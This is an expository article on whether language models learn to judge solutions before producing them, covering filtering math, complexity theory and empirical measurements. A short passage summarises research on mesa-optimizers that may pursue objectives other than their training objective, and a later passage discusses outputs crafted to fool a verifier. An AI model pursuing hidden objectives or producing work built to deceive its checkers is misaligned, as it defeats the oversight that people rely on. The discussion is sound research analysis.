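# The generation-verification gap in trained models: whether judging a solution is learned before producing one

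## What the gap is and how it is measured

A language model can write a solution to a problem or judge one that has already been written. The generation-verification gap measures how much judging can improve on generation alone. Its size matters because a family of methods depends on it. In these methods, a model writes many answers, the same model or another one judges them, and the system keeps those that pass, either to give to a user or to train the next version of the model.

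Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, illustrate the idea with a school word problem about how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. A model asked to solve it may work out that 50 minutes is five sixths of an hour and correctly answer $10. Asked again, with some randomness in how it picks its words, it may treat 50 minutes as half an hour and answer $6. If the model is then asked whether $6 is correct and says no, it has caught a mistake it made when solving the problem, so asking it to judge answers as well as produce them can help.

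The hope behind these methods is usually summarized as "verification is easier than generation", which covers three different claims. A model might learn to judge earlier in training than it learns to solve, a finished model's verdicts might be more reliable than its solutions, and checking might take less computation than finding. Any of these can hold without the others. Checking a filled Sudoku grid only requires reading along the rows, columns and boxes, yet most of the models that Song and colleagues tried gained nothing from judging their own grids. A model may also end up equally reliable at judging and solving after learning them at very different points in training, and no test of the finished model would reveal the difference in timing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifying the answer to a question of plain fact takes essentially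 the same knowledge as giving it, so checking may save no effort on such questions. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI systems discover new knowledge, includes the case where checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, so that checking limits the speed of discovery.

### Generators, verifiers and evaluators

A candidate is a proposed solution, right or wrong. A generator is a model that produces candidates, and a verifier is a model that judges whether a finished candidate is correct, or ranks several. In self-verification, one model does both. Candidates can also be checked without a verifier model, as when unit tests check computer programs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained a model on mathematics problems without an answer key, and counted an answer as correct when it matched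 the most common answer among the model's own samples.

Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A language model's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so its policy is its probability distribution over the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. A generator is this policy run until the answer is complete. Developers train a reward model to score finished outputs, usually using human preferences or correctness labels. A value function estimates how good the final outcome will be, given a partial state.

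In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A finished puzzle can be checked without a trained network, but a player in mid-puzzle has to judge which of several unfinished boards is the most promising. A value function provides that judgment by predicting the reward that will follow from a position. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a value network on 100 million board positions, each with the total reward that followed, from the play of a trained agent that solved close to 60% of its puzzles. A search then used the network's predictions to compare unfinished boards.

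"Evaluator" is the broader term for anything that scores candidates, finished or partial, so that a search can choose among them. Scoring a partial answer is a different skill from judging a finished one, because the prospects of a half-written proof depend on who will complete it, while the correctness of a finished answer doesn't depend on who wrote it. Early states also give an evaluator little information. *OASES* (2026), a study of models that look up information over several turns, trained a model to score its own unfinished searches. The training helped most at the intermediate turns. At the start, the evaluator had only the question to go on, and there was little room to improve. An evaluator that judges finished answers well may therefore still score partial ones poorly, which limits its use in choosing what to write next.

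### The gap as a gain from filtering

Song and colleagues define the gap by what a verifier's scores do to a generator's accuracy. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers that generator f gives; for problems with a right answer, this is the share it gets right. A verifier g scores each answer, and a weighting rule turns the scores into weights. The simplest rule gives weight 1 to answers above a threshold and 0 to the rest, which is plain filtering. Multiplying the generator's probability for each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each problem again add up to one, yields a reweighted generator. Then

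gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

In the babysitting example, the generator writes five answers. Three reach the correct total of $10 by different routes, one gives $6, and one gives $8 by adding an invented $2 bonus to the $6. Accuracy before filtering is therefore 60%. The verifier judges only three of the five answers correctly. It accepts two of the $10 answers and rejects the $6 answer, but it wrongly rejects the third $10 answer and accepts the $8 answer. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

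When the gap is measured in percentage points, a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the distance between the generator's accuracy and a perfect score. In the example, that distance is 40 points, so the relative gap is one sixth. They measured both gaps on base models, which are language models that have been pretrained on text but not trained further, so that later tuning would not affect the results.

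The accuracy after filtering follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of the generator's candidates that are correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Of all candidates, a fraction p·TPR is both correct and accepted, and a fraction (1−p)·FPR is wrong but accepted. Hence

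accuracy after filtering = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR).

This is Bayes' rule. Suppose p = 0.2, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.3. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct and the verifier accepts 180 of them, while 800 are wrong and it accepts 240 of them. Of the 420 accepted candidates, 43% are correct, which is more than double the original 20%, but most are still wrong. When correct candidates are rare, even a strict verifier can accept more wrong candidates than correct ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works out a case in which 1% of proposals are correct and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Only 47.6% of the accepted proposals are correct.

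Filtering raises accuracy above p exactly when TPR is larger than the overall acceptance rate, p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR. If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, subtracting p·TPR from both sides and dividing by 1−p reduces this condition to TPR > FPR. The gap is therefore positive whenever the verifier accepts correct candidates even slightly more often than wrong ones, and negative when it accepts wrong ones more often. The size of the gain depends on the ratio of the two rates, because filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR. In the worked case, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4.

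The formula applies to one problem at a time, or to a set of equally hard ones. Rates pooled over many problems can make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer to easy problems and rejects every answer to hard ones. Easy problems have a higher share of correct candidates, so the pooled TPR is higher than the pooled FPR, even though the verifier treats right and wrong answers to the same problem identically. Iyengar (2026) reports a milder case in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, where a scorer of candidate repairs to real software ranked a correct repair above a wrong one 79% of the time with all tasks pooled and 75% of the time within a task. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this distortion because it reweights within each problem.

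### The ceiling on resampling

One might hope to make up for a mediocre verifier by trying more often: draw a candidate, and if the verifier rejects it, draw another. This does not get past the 43%. Each accepted candidate, whether it arrives on the first draw or the fiftieth, has the same probability of being correct, namely the accuracy after filtering. More draws only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar gives the exact expression for N draws when the system hands in a random accepted candidate and an empty hand counts as failure:

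success = (accuracy after filtering) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the overall rate of acceptance, 0.42 in the worked case. One draw succeeds 18% of the time, five draws 40%, ten draws just under 43%, and further draws add almost nothing. Meanwhile the chance that at least one of the ten candidates is correct has risen to 89%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) worked out what this means in practice for code that has to pass unit tests. If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of a weak model's test-passing programs that are correct, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, however many samples it draws. Only false positives impose this limit. A proof checker that never accepts a faulty proof does not impose it, and if the checker sometimes rejects a good proof, the model just needs to draw more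 samples.

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts on each candidate raises the ceiling only if it increases the ratio of TPR to FPR, and lowers the ceiling if that ratio falls. Voting may not help, because verdicts on the same answer tend to be wrong together. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Another method, best-of-N, draws N candidates and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Its limit is the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than the share among all candidates that pass a threshold, depending on whether the verifier's most confident verdicts are its most accurate.

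A system can generate a correct answer and still fail to select it. Iyengar finds that, with enough samples, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one correct answer for 98% of a set of MATH problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples stays near 43%. Some researchers call this shortfall the "generation-verification gap". *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of problems with at least one correct candidate minus the share on which the system picks a correct one. A large gap in this sense means that the verifier is failing, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it means that the verifier is helping. Other uses are looser. Shafayat and colleagues apply the phrase to any domain where solving is hard and checking is easy. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement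 Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers with its uncertainty about its best-of-N answers, without considering whether either is correct. Without a qualifier, the term is best kept for Song and colleagues' sense, the gain from filtering.

### Three measures that can disagree

The gain from filtering is one of three common ways to compare the two abilities. A simpler one compares a model's accuracy as a solver with its balanced accuracy as a judge, which is the average of the share of correct candidates it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ask a model for a fact and then, separately, whether a proposed answer is right. In the third, the model chooses among its own samples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*,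 draw several answers from a model, score one at random, then have the model pick the best of them and score its pick. The difference between the two scores is the gain from letting the model choose.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the babysitting example, the solver is right 60% of the time. The judge accepts two thirds of the correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. By the first comparison, the model judges slightly worse than it solves, yet filtering its answers by those judgements raises its accuracy. If the model had to pick one of the five answers, it might well pick the $8.

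Verifiers with almost the same balanced accuracy can produce very different gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports error rates for a language-model verifier on MATH-500 and for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The last column below shows the result of putting those rates into the filtering formula for a generator that is right one time in five.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy after filtering, p = 0.2 |
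|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 30% | 80% | 43% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 75% | 38% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 79% | 88% |

The reward model rejects two in five correct answers, but it is by far the most useful filter of the three because it hardly ever accepts a wrong one. Lu and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure did not rise together across 21 models. Models that were better at solving tended to give more accurate verdicts, but they did not gain more from checking their own work.

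Balanced accuracy is also hard to compare with accuracy on open-ended generation, because guessing scores much higher on the first. A judge that guesses at random scores 50%, while a solver that guesses the final score of a basketball game scores close to zero. The raw comparison would therefore show a gap of nearly 50 points for a model that knows nothing. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a judge could get by always giving the more likely verdict, so if nine in ten candidates are correct, only accuracy above 90% counts. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs that models write, likewise normalises balanced accuracy so that a verifier that rejects everything contributes zero.

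Such corrections make judges comparable with one another, but they do not put judging and solving on one scale. On basketball games from around 2013, Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 84%, so judging led by 34 points. Subtracting the score expected from guessing puts solving ahead, with 50 points against 34 for judging. If the scores are instead rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, judging leads again, with 68 against 50. The data don't determine which conversion is right. Jiang and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because the solver and judge work from the same candidates. A judge that guesses gets the same score as the solver, and neither can do better than the best candidate in the set. However,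 neither this measure nor the gain from filtering can detect judging ability on problems where the samples are all right or all wrong.

The choice of wrong candidates matters as much as the choice of measure. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", so a test with many obviously wrong answers will overstate a model's ability to judge. AceMath-7B-RM's low false positive rate was measured on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting correct ones, which may explain part of its lead in the table. When models generate the wrong candidates, stronger models' errors are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B judge other models' mathematics solutions. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one.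 Because it accepted the other 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, filtering would improve accuracy only if it accepted more than 83% of the correct ones. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones tended to make a mistake early and reason consistently from it.

A model that checks claims for a user should be tested on plausible errors from other sources, while a model that improves its own answers or searches among them should be tested on its own errors. Jiang and colleagues make this point against an earlier comparison by West and colleagues, in which models picked the true answer from among distractors. A model's own samples may not include the true answer.

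### Three classes of gap

Results also depend on the kind of problem, and Davidson and colleagues sort gaps into three classes. A factual gap is the difference between recalling and recognising, as when someone cannot produce a name but knows it on a list. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and trace them to particular sentences in the training data. A computational gap arises where a solution takes long to find but little time to check, as with Sudoku. Researchers can score this objectively too, but the skill seems to draw on many scattered training examples, so its origin is hard to locate. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great prose and being able to write it. There is no agreed answer key for this class, so the p, TPR and FPR of the filtering formula have no settled values. A finding in one class is weak evidence about another, especially about whether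 judging or producing is learned first, because recognising a fact may only require having seen it before, whereas checking a calculation requires carrying out a procedure.

### Why the order matters for search

A search over candidates needs something that proposes them, an evaluator that scores them, and a selection step that acts on the scores. Without an evaluator, generating more candidates doesn't help. If each candidate is correct with probability p, a random pick from ten is also correct with probability p, but generating ten takes ten times the compute. Good proposals also matter. In Sokoban experiments in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018), a tree search guided by a value function alone solved about 30% of puzzles, while one that also used a learned policy to suggest moves solved about 65%. Both simulated 25 lines of play per move.

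In those systems, programmers wrote the search. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what would follow if training produced a search inside a network, that is, a process that looks through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented in the network. They worried that such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, might pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on, and that safety properties of the training process might not carry over to it. There is now some evidence that training can produce planning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly decoded a Sokoban network that had no search built in, and found that it extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and prunes the last steps of plans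 that fail.

Training tends to strengthen mechanisms that immediately improve results. Generating candidate answers internally improves results only once the network can distinguish better candidates from worse ones, so search over candidates can't become useful before the network has a usable evaluator. If models learn to judge before they learn to produce, the evaluator may already exist when the first decent candidates appear; otherwise, search can't help until it develops. Showing that a model judges well when prompted doesn't settle which comes first, because the model may judge complete answers well and still be unable to score the unfinished candidates that an internal search would have to compare before the model writes anything.

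## What complexity theory says about checking and finding

The main theoretical reason to expect judging to be easier than producing comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Its most famous open question, whether P equals NP, is roughly whether solutions that are quick to check are always quick to find.

### Checking an assignment and searching for one

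P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can settle in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here is a small one with variables a, b, c and d:

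1. a or b or c
2. a or not b or d
3. a or not c or not d
4. b or not c or d
5. not b or c or not d
6. not a or b or c

Suppose someone proposes that a, c and d are true and b is false. Clauses 1 to 3 hold because a is true, clause 4 because d is true, clause 5 because b is false, and clause 6 because c is true. Checking the proposal took six quick look-ups, and checking one for a formula with a thousand clauses would take a thousand.

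Without a proposed assignment to check, one can try the sixteen possible assignments in order, starting with every variable false. The first eleven fail, and the twelfth is the one above. Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. With 100 variables there are about 10^30, and a machine testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all. Practical solvers skip most assignments and often handle much larger formulas, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula.

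3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time program can translate any problem in NP into it. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no fast method for 3-SAT exists. Most complexity theorists believe it, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it.

The same formula shows why partial solutions are harder to judge than complete ones. Suppose a is false and the other variables are still open. No clause has failed yet, but no values for the other variables will satisfy the formula. If b is true, clause 2 forces d to be true, clause 5 then forces c to be true, and clause 3 fails. If b is false, clause 1 forces c to be true, clause 4 forces d to be true, and clause 3 fails again. Anyone who could always tell whether a partial assignment can be completed successfully could solve the formula without searching, by fixing one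 variable at a time and always choosing a value that still allows a solution. That would take four judgments here and 100 for a formula with 100 variables. So if P ≠ NP, no fast program can judge every partial assignment correctly, even though judging complete ones is trivial.

The conjecture concerns the hardest instances as problems grow without limit, not what a model learns. Models train on instances of ordinary size, many of which may be easy to solve. The conjecture also covers only the checking of proposed solutions. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula has a solution, but there is no known way to give a short proof for every formula that has none, so a model that reports "no solution exists" may have made a claim that is very hard to check. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, has no built-in tendency to find fast algorithms first.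 What it finds depends on the training signal and on what the network can represent, so a model may fail to learn even a simple check, as Song and colleagues' Sudoku results suggest.

### The program that halts

NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking naturally looks easy there. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) and gave a problem for which checking is harder than finding a solution. The task is to write a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops is enough, but checking is impossible in general because no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

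The impossibility applies only to a judge that has to handle every program. In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that judges rarely have to. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do that by building a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile that is barely over six inches would take precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asked for a halting program and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can send it back without finding out whether arithmetic is consistent.

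In terms of the filtering formula, this judge gives up true positives to avoid false ones. For example, a checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls has a false positive rate of zero, because all such programs halt. If half of a generator's programs halt, and one in twenty of those has no loops or recursion, the checker accepts one candidate in forty. If a task requires a loop, the checker rejects every solution. A less strict checker could accept loops that visibly end, such as one that counts down from a fixed number, but the generator would have to write its loops that way.

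Another commenter thought Wentworth had misunderstood what "verify" means. Checking in NP means checking a solution together with its supporting evidence, and the halting example left out the evidence. A judge could demand a proof that the program halts and send back any proof that is too hard to follow. Another example from the comments is a number that is the product of exactly two primes. It is easy to produce one by multiplying two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a number has this form from the product alone. Given the two factors as well, one can quickly multiply them and test each for primality.

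Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, gave a general argument that checking never has to be harder than finding. P and NP are classes of questions, and they don't specify what form a proof should take. If some program can find proofs for a given question, a verifier can ignore whatever proof it receives and run that program itself. The conjecture that P ≠ NP means that for some questions, checking is far easier than finding. Kosoy's construction also shows why a trained model might not learn to judge first. If the model judges by solving the problem again and comparing answers, it has to learn to solve the problem before it can judge this way.

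Wentworth replied that the danger lies in candidates built to fool the judge. A judge who rejects unclear work can still accept work that only looks clear. For example, secure software is easier to write than to certify, because a single hidden flaw makes it insecure. Christiano agreed that certifying arbitrary software is harder than writing secure software, but answered that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so AI systems could search for flaws and people could confirm them. He asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even then. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano answered that one can look at cases where the truth can be settled, such as when someone demonstrates an attack on the software. He had found, in results from a contest for deceptive C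 code, that laypeople could quickly recognise the attacks when shown them. A third commenter added that confirming flaws one by one never establishes that none remain.

The exchange reflects a wider disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano considers verification generally easy, and inferred that on this view delegating work is generally viable too. The worry about adversaries applies in a milder form to a model that judges its own candidate answers, even if nothing is trying to deceive anyone, because keeping the best-scoring answer out of a thousand favours errors the verifier can't detect.

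In the halting example, a model could learn to write programs that halt by reusing a few safe patterns, well before it could judge whether unfamiliar programs halt. Generation can be learned before verification whenever a few familiar patterns cover the correct solutions a model needs to produce but not the candidates it has to judge.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

P and NP classify problems by running time, but a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is limited by the fixed number of layers it uses to produce each token. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the transformer can't add layers when a problem needs more steps in sequence. The matching complexity class is TC0, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal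 proved that such circuits can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this to argue that verification is easier than generation for transformers in particular. The paper treats a long deduction as a path through a directed graph. Each node is an intermediate conclusion, each edge is a valid inference, and a solution leads from the premises to the goal. Suppose a model has proposed the path A, C, F, H. A circuit can check it by looking up the edges from A to C, from C to F and from F to H simultaneously, then testing whether all three exist. A longer path needs a wider circuit but not a deeper one, so the check lies in TC0.

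Finding a path appears to need more depth. If each conclusion follows from a single earlier one, the problem is ordinary reachability in a directed graph, which is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If some conclusions need several premises at once, the problem is P-hard, or at least as hard as everything in P. A transformer of fixed depth could solve it in one pass only if TC0 contained all of P, which few theorists believe but nobody has ruled out. In TC1, depth may grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, which is enough to find every connection in an ordinary graph by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths considered. Feng and colleagues are therefore mistaken in arguing that finding a path in such a graph is probably beyond TC1. Their argument still rules out a fixed number of layers if TC0 doesn't contain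 NL.

The checker's advantage depends largely on how the deduction is presented. The proof assumes that every step is written out and that the graph is either in the prompt or stored in the model's weights, so the checker can test each step by looking it up in a table. If the candidate is a bare answer ("H follows from A"), the checker has to work out whether any path exists and loses its advantage. If a step needs several premises, the candidate has to support each one, because a single path doesn't establish that the other premises hold. Real arguments in mathematics or law also contain steps that no table lists, and judging one of those may take as much reasoning as the rest of the problem.

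The comparison also allows the generator only one pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs its layers again for every token, so it can write out a sequential search that it couldn't do internally. The theorem therefore applies most directly to verdicts and answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. Memorisation can narrow the gap too. A model that has stored an ordinary graph could also store the next step for every pair of starting point and goal, and then produce paths by look-up as well.

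The experiments in the same paper don't test the theorem. Feng and colleagues had three small language models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They used the last answer, rather than the true one, as a reference. The better a model's own answer predicted the reference, the less strongly they trained the model on that answer. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the largest gains available from letting one of the models choose among another's samples shrank by 26% to 40%. But the models scored samples by the probability they assigned to the text, without checking individual steps. The result shows that one model's probabilities can help select another's answers, but not whether any of the models had learned the parallel check described in the proof.

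### Judging unfinished work

A search also needs to compare partial solutions, and the theory is less encouraging about these. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Guhao Feng and Zhong (2023) asked how complex a circuit or network must be to represent each thing a reinforcement learner might learn. They studied decision processes, which consist of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward. The optimal policy picks the best action in each state. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the finished solution is correct, the reward function is a verifier for finished solutions and Q* is a perfect evaluator of partial ones.

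Their first construction turns 3-SAT into such a process. The player sees a formula and either gives up, for a reward of 0.5, or tries to satisfy it. A player who tries sets the variables one at a time and receives 1 if the final assignment makes every clause true, and 0 otherwise. Feng and Zhong proved that the reward and the rule for the next state can be computed in AC0, which is like TC0 without the majority gates. Computing the optimal policy or the optimal value at the first move is NP-complete, because the player should try exactly when the formula has a solution. The same holds when any other NP-complete problem replaces 3-SAT.

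In the example with six clauses, trying is worth 1. The value stays at 1 if the player sets a to true but drops to 0 if the player sets a to false, even though no clause has failed yet. The difficulty lies in the early moves. At the last step, as Feng and Zhong note, the value of an action is the reward, so the perfect evaluator is just an ordinary checker.

In the 3-SAT process, choosing well and evaluating well are equally hard. A second construction separates them. The state is a logic circuit together with a value for each node, which may be 0, 1 or unknown. At each step the player picks a node, and if the node's inputs already have values, the process fills in the node's own value. The player earns a reward when the output node has the value 1. Take a circuit with five nodes:

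- node 1 is the constant 1;
- node 2 is the constant 1;
- node 3 is (node 1 AND node 2);
- node 4 is (NOT node 1);
- node 5, the output, is (node 3 OR node 4).

An optimal policy is to pick the lowest-numbered node that has no value yet but whose inputs all have values (constants need no inputs). The table shows each step of this policy on the circuit and on a second version in which node 2 is the constant 0.

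| Step | Node picked | Values of nodes 1–5, node 2 = 1 | Values of nodes 1–5, node 2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 ? ? ? ? | 1 ? ? ? ? |
| 2 | 2 | 1 1 ? ? ? | 1 0 ? ? ? |
| 3 | 3 | 1 1 1 ? ? | 1 0 0 ? ? |
| 4 | 4 | 1 1 1 0 ? | 1 0 0 0 ? |
| 5 | 5 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 6 | any | reward 1 | reward 0 |

The policy's choices are the same in both columns. They depend on which nodes have values, not on what those values are, and a circuit of fixed depth can work that out for all nodes at once. But the value of the starting position is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and finding out which requires evaluating the whole circuit, which in a larger one may mean working through hundreds of layers of gates in order. Feng and Zhong proved that computing the optimal value here is P-complete, so a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can't represent it unless TC0 equals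 P. A player could therefore act perfectly from the first move without knowing whether it would win.

No decision process with a manageable number of actions reverses this order. Anyone who has the exact action values can read off the best action by taking the maximum:

π*(s) = the action a with the largest Q*(s, a).

Comparing the values takes only a shallow circuit when the number of actions is polynomial in the size of the state. Feng and Zhong conclude that, apart from this small overhead, exact values are never simpler than the optimal policy. Their ordering also ranks the rules of the process as simpler than the optimal policy, but this doesn't always hold. If a process has complicated dynamics and gives no reward, every action is optimal and every value is zero, so the rules are the hardest part to represent.

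Feng and Zhong connect representation to learning through bounds on how much data reinforcement learning needs, which typically grow with the logarithm of the number of functions the learner chooses among. A simpler target fits in a smaller set of functions, so it should need fewer examples. The same argument supports the claim that reward models need less data than policies. Taken at face value, it suggests that a model would learn early to check finished, fully written-out answers, but it gives no reason to expect the model to evaluate partial answers exactly before it has a good policy. However, the bounds assume that someone has chosen a suitable set of functions in advance, whereas a language model learns everything with one set of weights, from text that may contain many solutions and few verdicts. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect models to learn checking first, but evidence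 from training could easily overturn that expectation.

### Whether approximate values escape

Search programs work with estimates instead of exact values, but rounding alone doesn't remove the difficulty. In the 3-SAT process, trying is worth either 1 or 0, so an estimate always within 0.4 of the true value would be enough to determine whether the formula has a solution. The values in the five-node circuit are just as far apart. More generally, if every estimate is off by less than half the difference between the best action and the next best, the action with the highest estimate is still the best one, so producing the estimates is at least as hard as choosing the best action.

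An evaluator that badly misjudges rare states may still be useful on the ones a search reaches, and worst-case theorems don't limit how simple such an evaluator could be. Feng and Zhong give some evidence on this from four simulated robots, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". They trained an agent to control each robot, recorded between 30,000 and 300,000 examples of its behaviour, and fitted networks of several sizes to the dynamics, the reward, the agent's policy and its action values. The action values always had the largest error relative to their natural variation, followed by the policy. So values were harder to approximate even on typical states. However, the policy was the output of a trained network, which makes it easier for another network to fit, and a larger fitting error doesn't show that the fitted values are too inaccurate to guide a search.

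An evaluator can also use more computation by completing the partial solution several times and checking the results. In the circuit process, one completion is enough because the simple policy ends by displaying the answer. In the six-clause formula, random completions succeed half the time if the player sets a to true and never if the player sets it to false, so ten attempts would almost certainly reveal the better choice. With 100 variables and a single solution, a random completion succeeds only once in 2^99 attempts even after the correct first choice, so sampling has practically no chance of distinguishing the two choices. The method needs a checker for finished work and a generator that already succeeds some of the time. A network can learn to predict the results in a single forward pass, as the Sokoban value network did, but that network learned from the play of an already competent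 agent.

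## Tests that compare the two abilities in the same finished model

Depending on the model, the task and how researchers ask for a verdict, a finished model may gain a lot from judging its own answers, gain nothing or lose accuracy. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes verification as typically easier than generation and presents this as the recurring finding of a large literature, but the measurements are less uniform.

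### Gains on school mathematics

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school word problems, and then judged each answer once. They asked for verdicts in three ways. With multiple choice, they compared the probabilities the model gave "Correct" and "Incorrect" as the next word, and kept the highest-scoring answers. With chain of thought, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compared answers in pairs, and the winners went on to the next round.

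Most of the gains were small. When Song and colleagues had the models write out scores and kept answers that scored at least 8, accuracy rose by at most 3.6 percentage points. When the models judged by multiple choice instead, keeping the top fifth of answers to each question changed accuracy by anywhere from −5.6 to +7.5 points. Whether Qwen-1.5 14B's judgments helped depended on how it was asked, since its accuracy fell 5.6 points with multiple choice but rose 1.7 with written scores.

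Even Qwen-2 72B's accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.8% with written scores. If all the questions were equally hard, it would have accepted correct answers only about 16% more often than wrong ones. The true ratio is probably higher, because judging answers can't raise accuracy on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves. They say that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had zero or negative gaps under nearly every method, although all three could solve some problems. Their full results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which solved 11% of the questions and gained at most 0.4 points. Llama-2 7B solved 12%, and its gaps were mostly positive but small. Qwen-2 0.5B solved 26%. It gained 3.4 points when it judged its answers by multiple choice and Song and colleagues kept the top fifth,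 but less than one point when it wrote out its judgments.

Qwen-1.5 0.5B could solve some problems even though its judgments were useless, which suggests that some ability to solve problems comes before the ability to judge solutions. But this is only one model, and a small finished model isn't the same as a large one early in training. Qwen-2 0.5B shows that a model's word probabilities can give a usable judgment even when its written judgments don't.

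Song and colleagues' main finding is about scale. With suitable methods, the relative gap, which compares the gain with the room left for improvement, rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. They conjecture that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that computation, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The gain in points showed no such trend, as the Qwen-2 results with written scores illustrate:

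| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

From 1.5B upwards, the gain in points fell slightly but grew as a share of the remaining errors. The evidence that the trend is linear is weak, because each family has only a few models, and in the Qwen-1.5 family the relative gap fell from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B. The trend also disappeared in two of the three families of instruction-tuned models that Song and colleagues tested.

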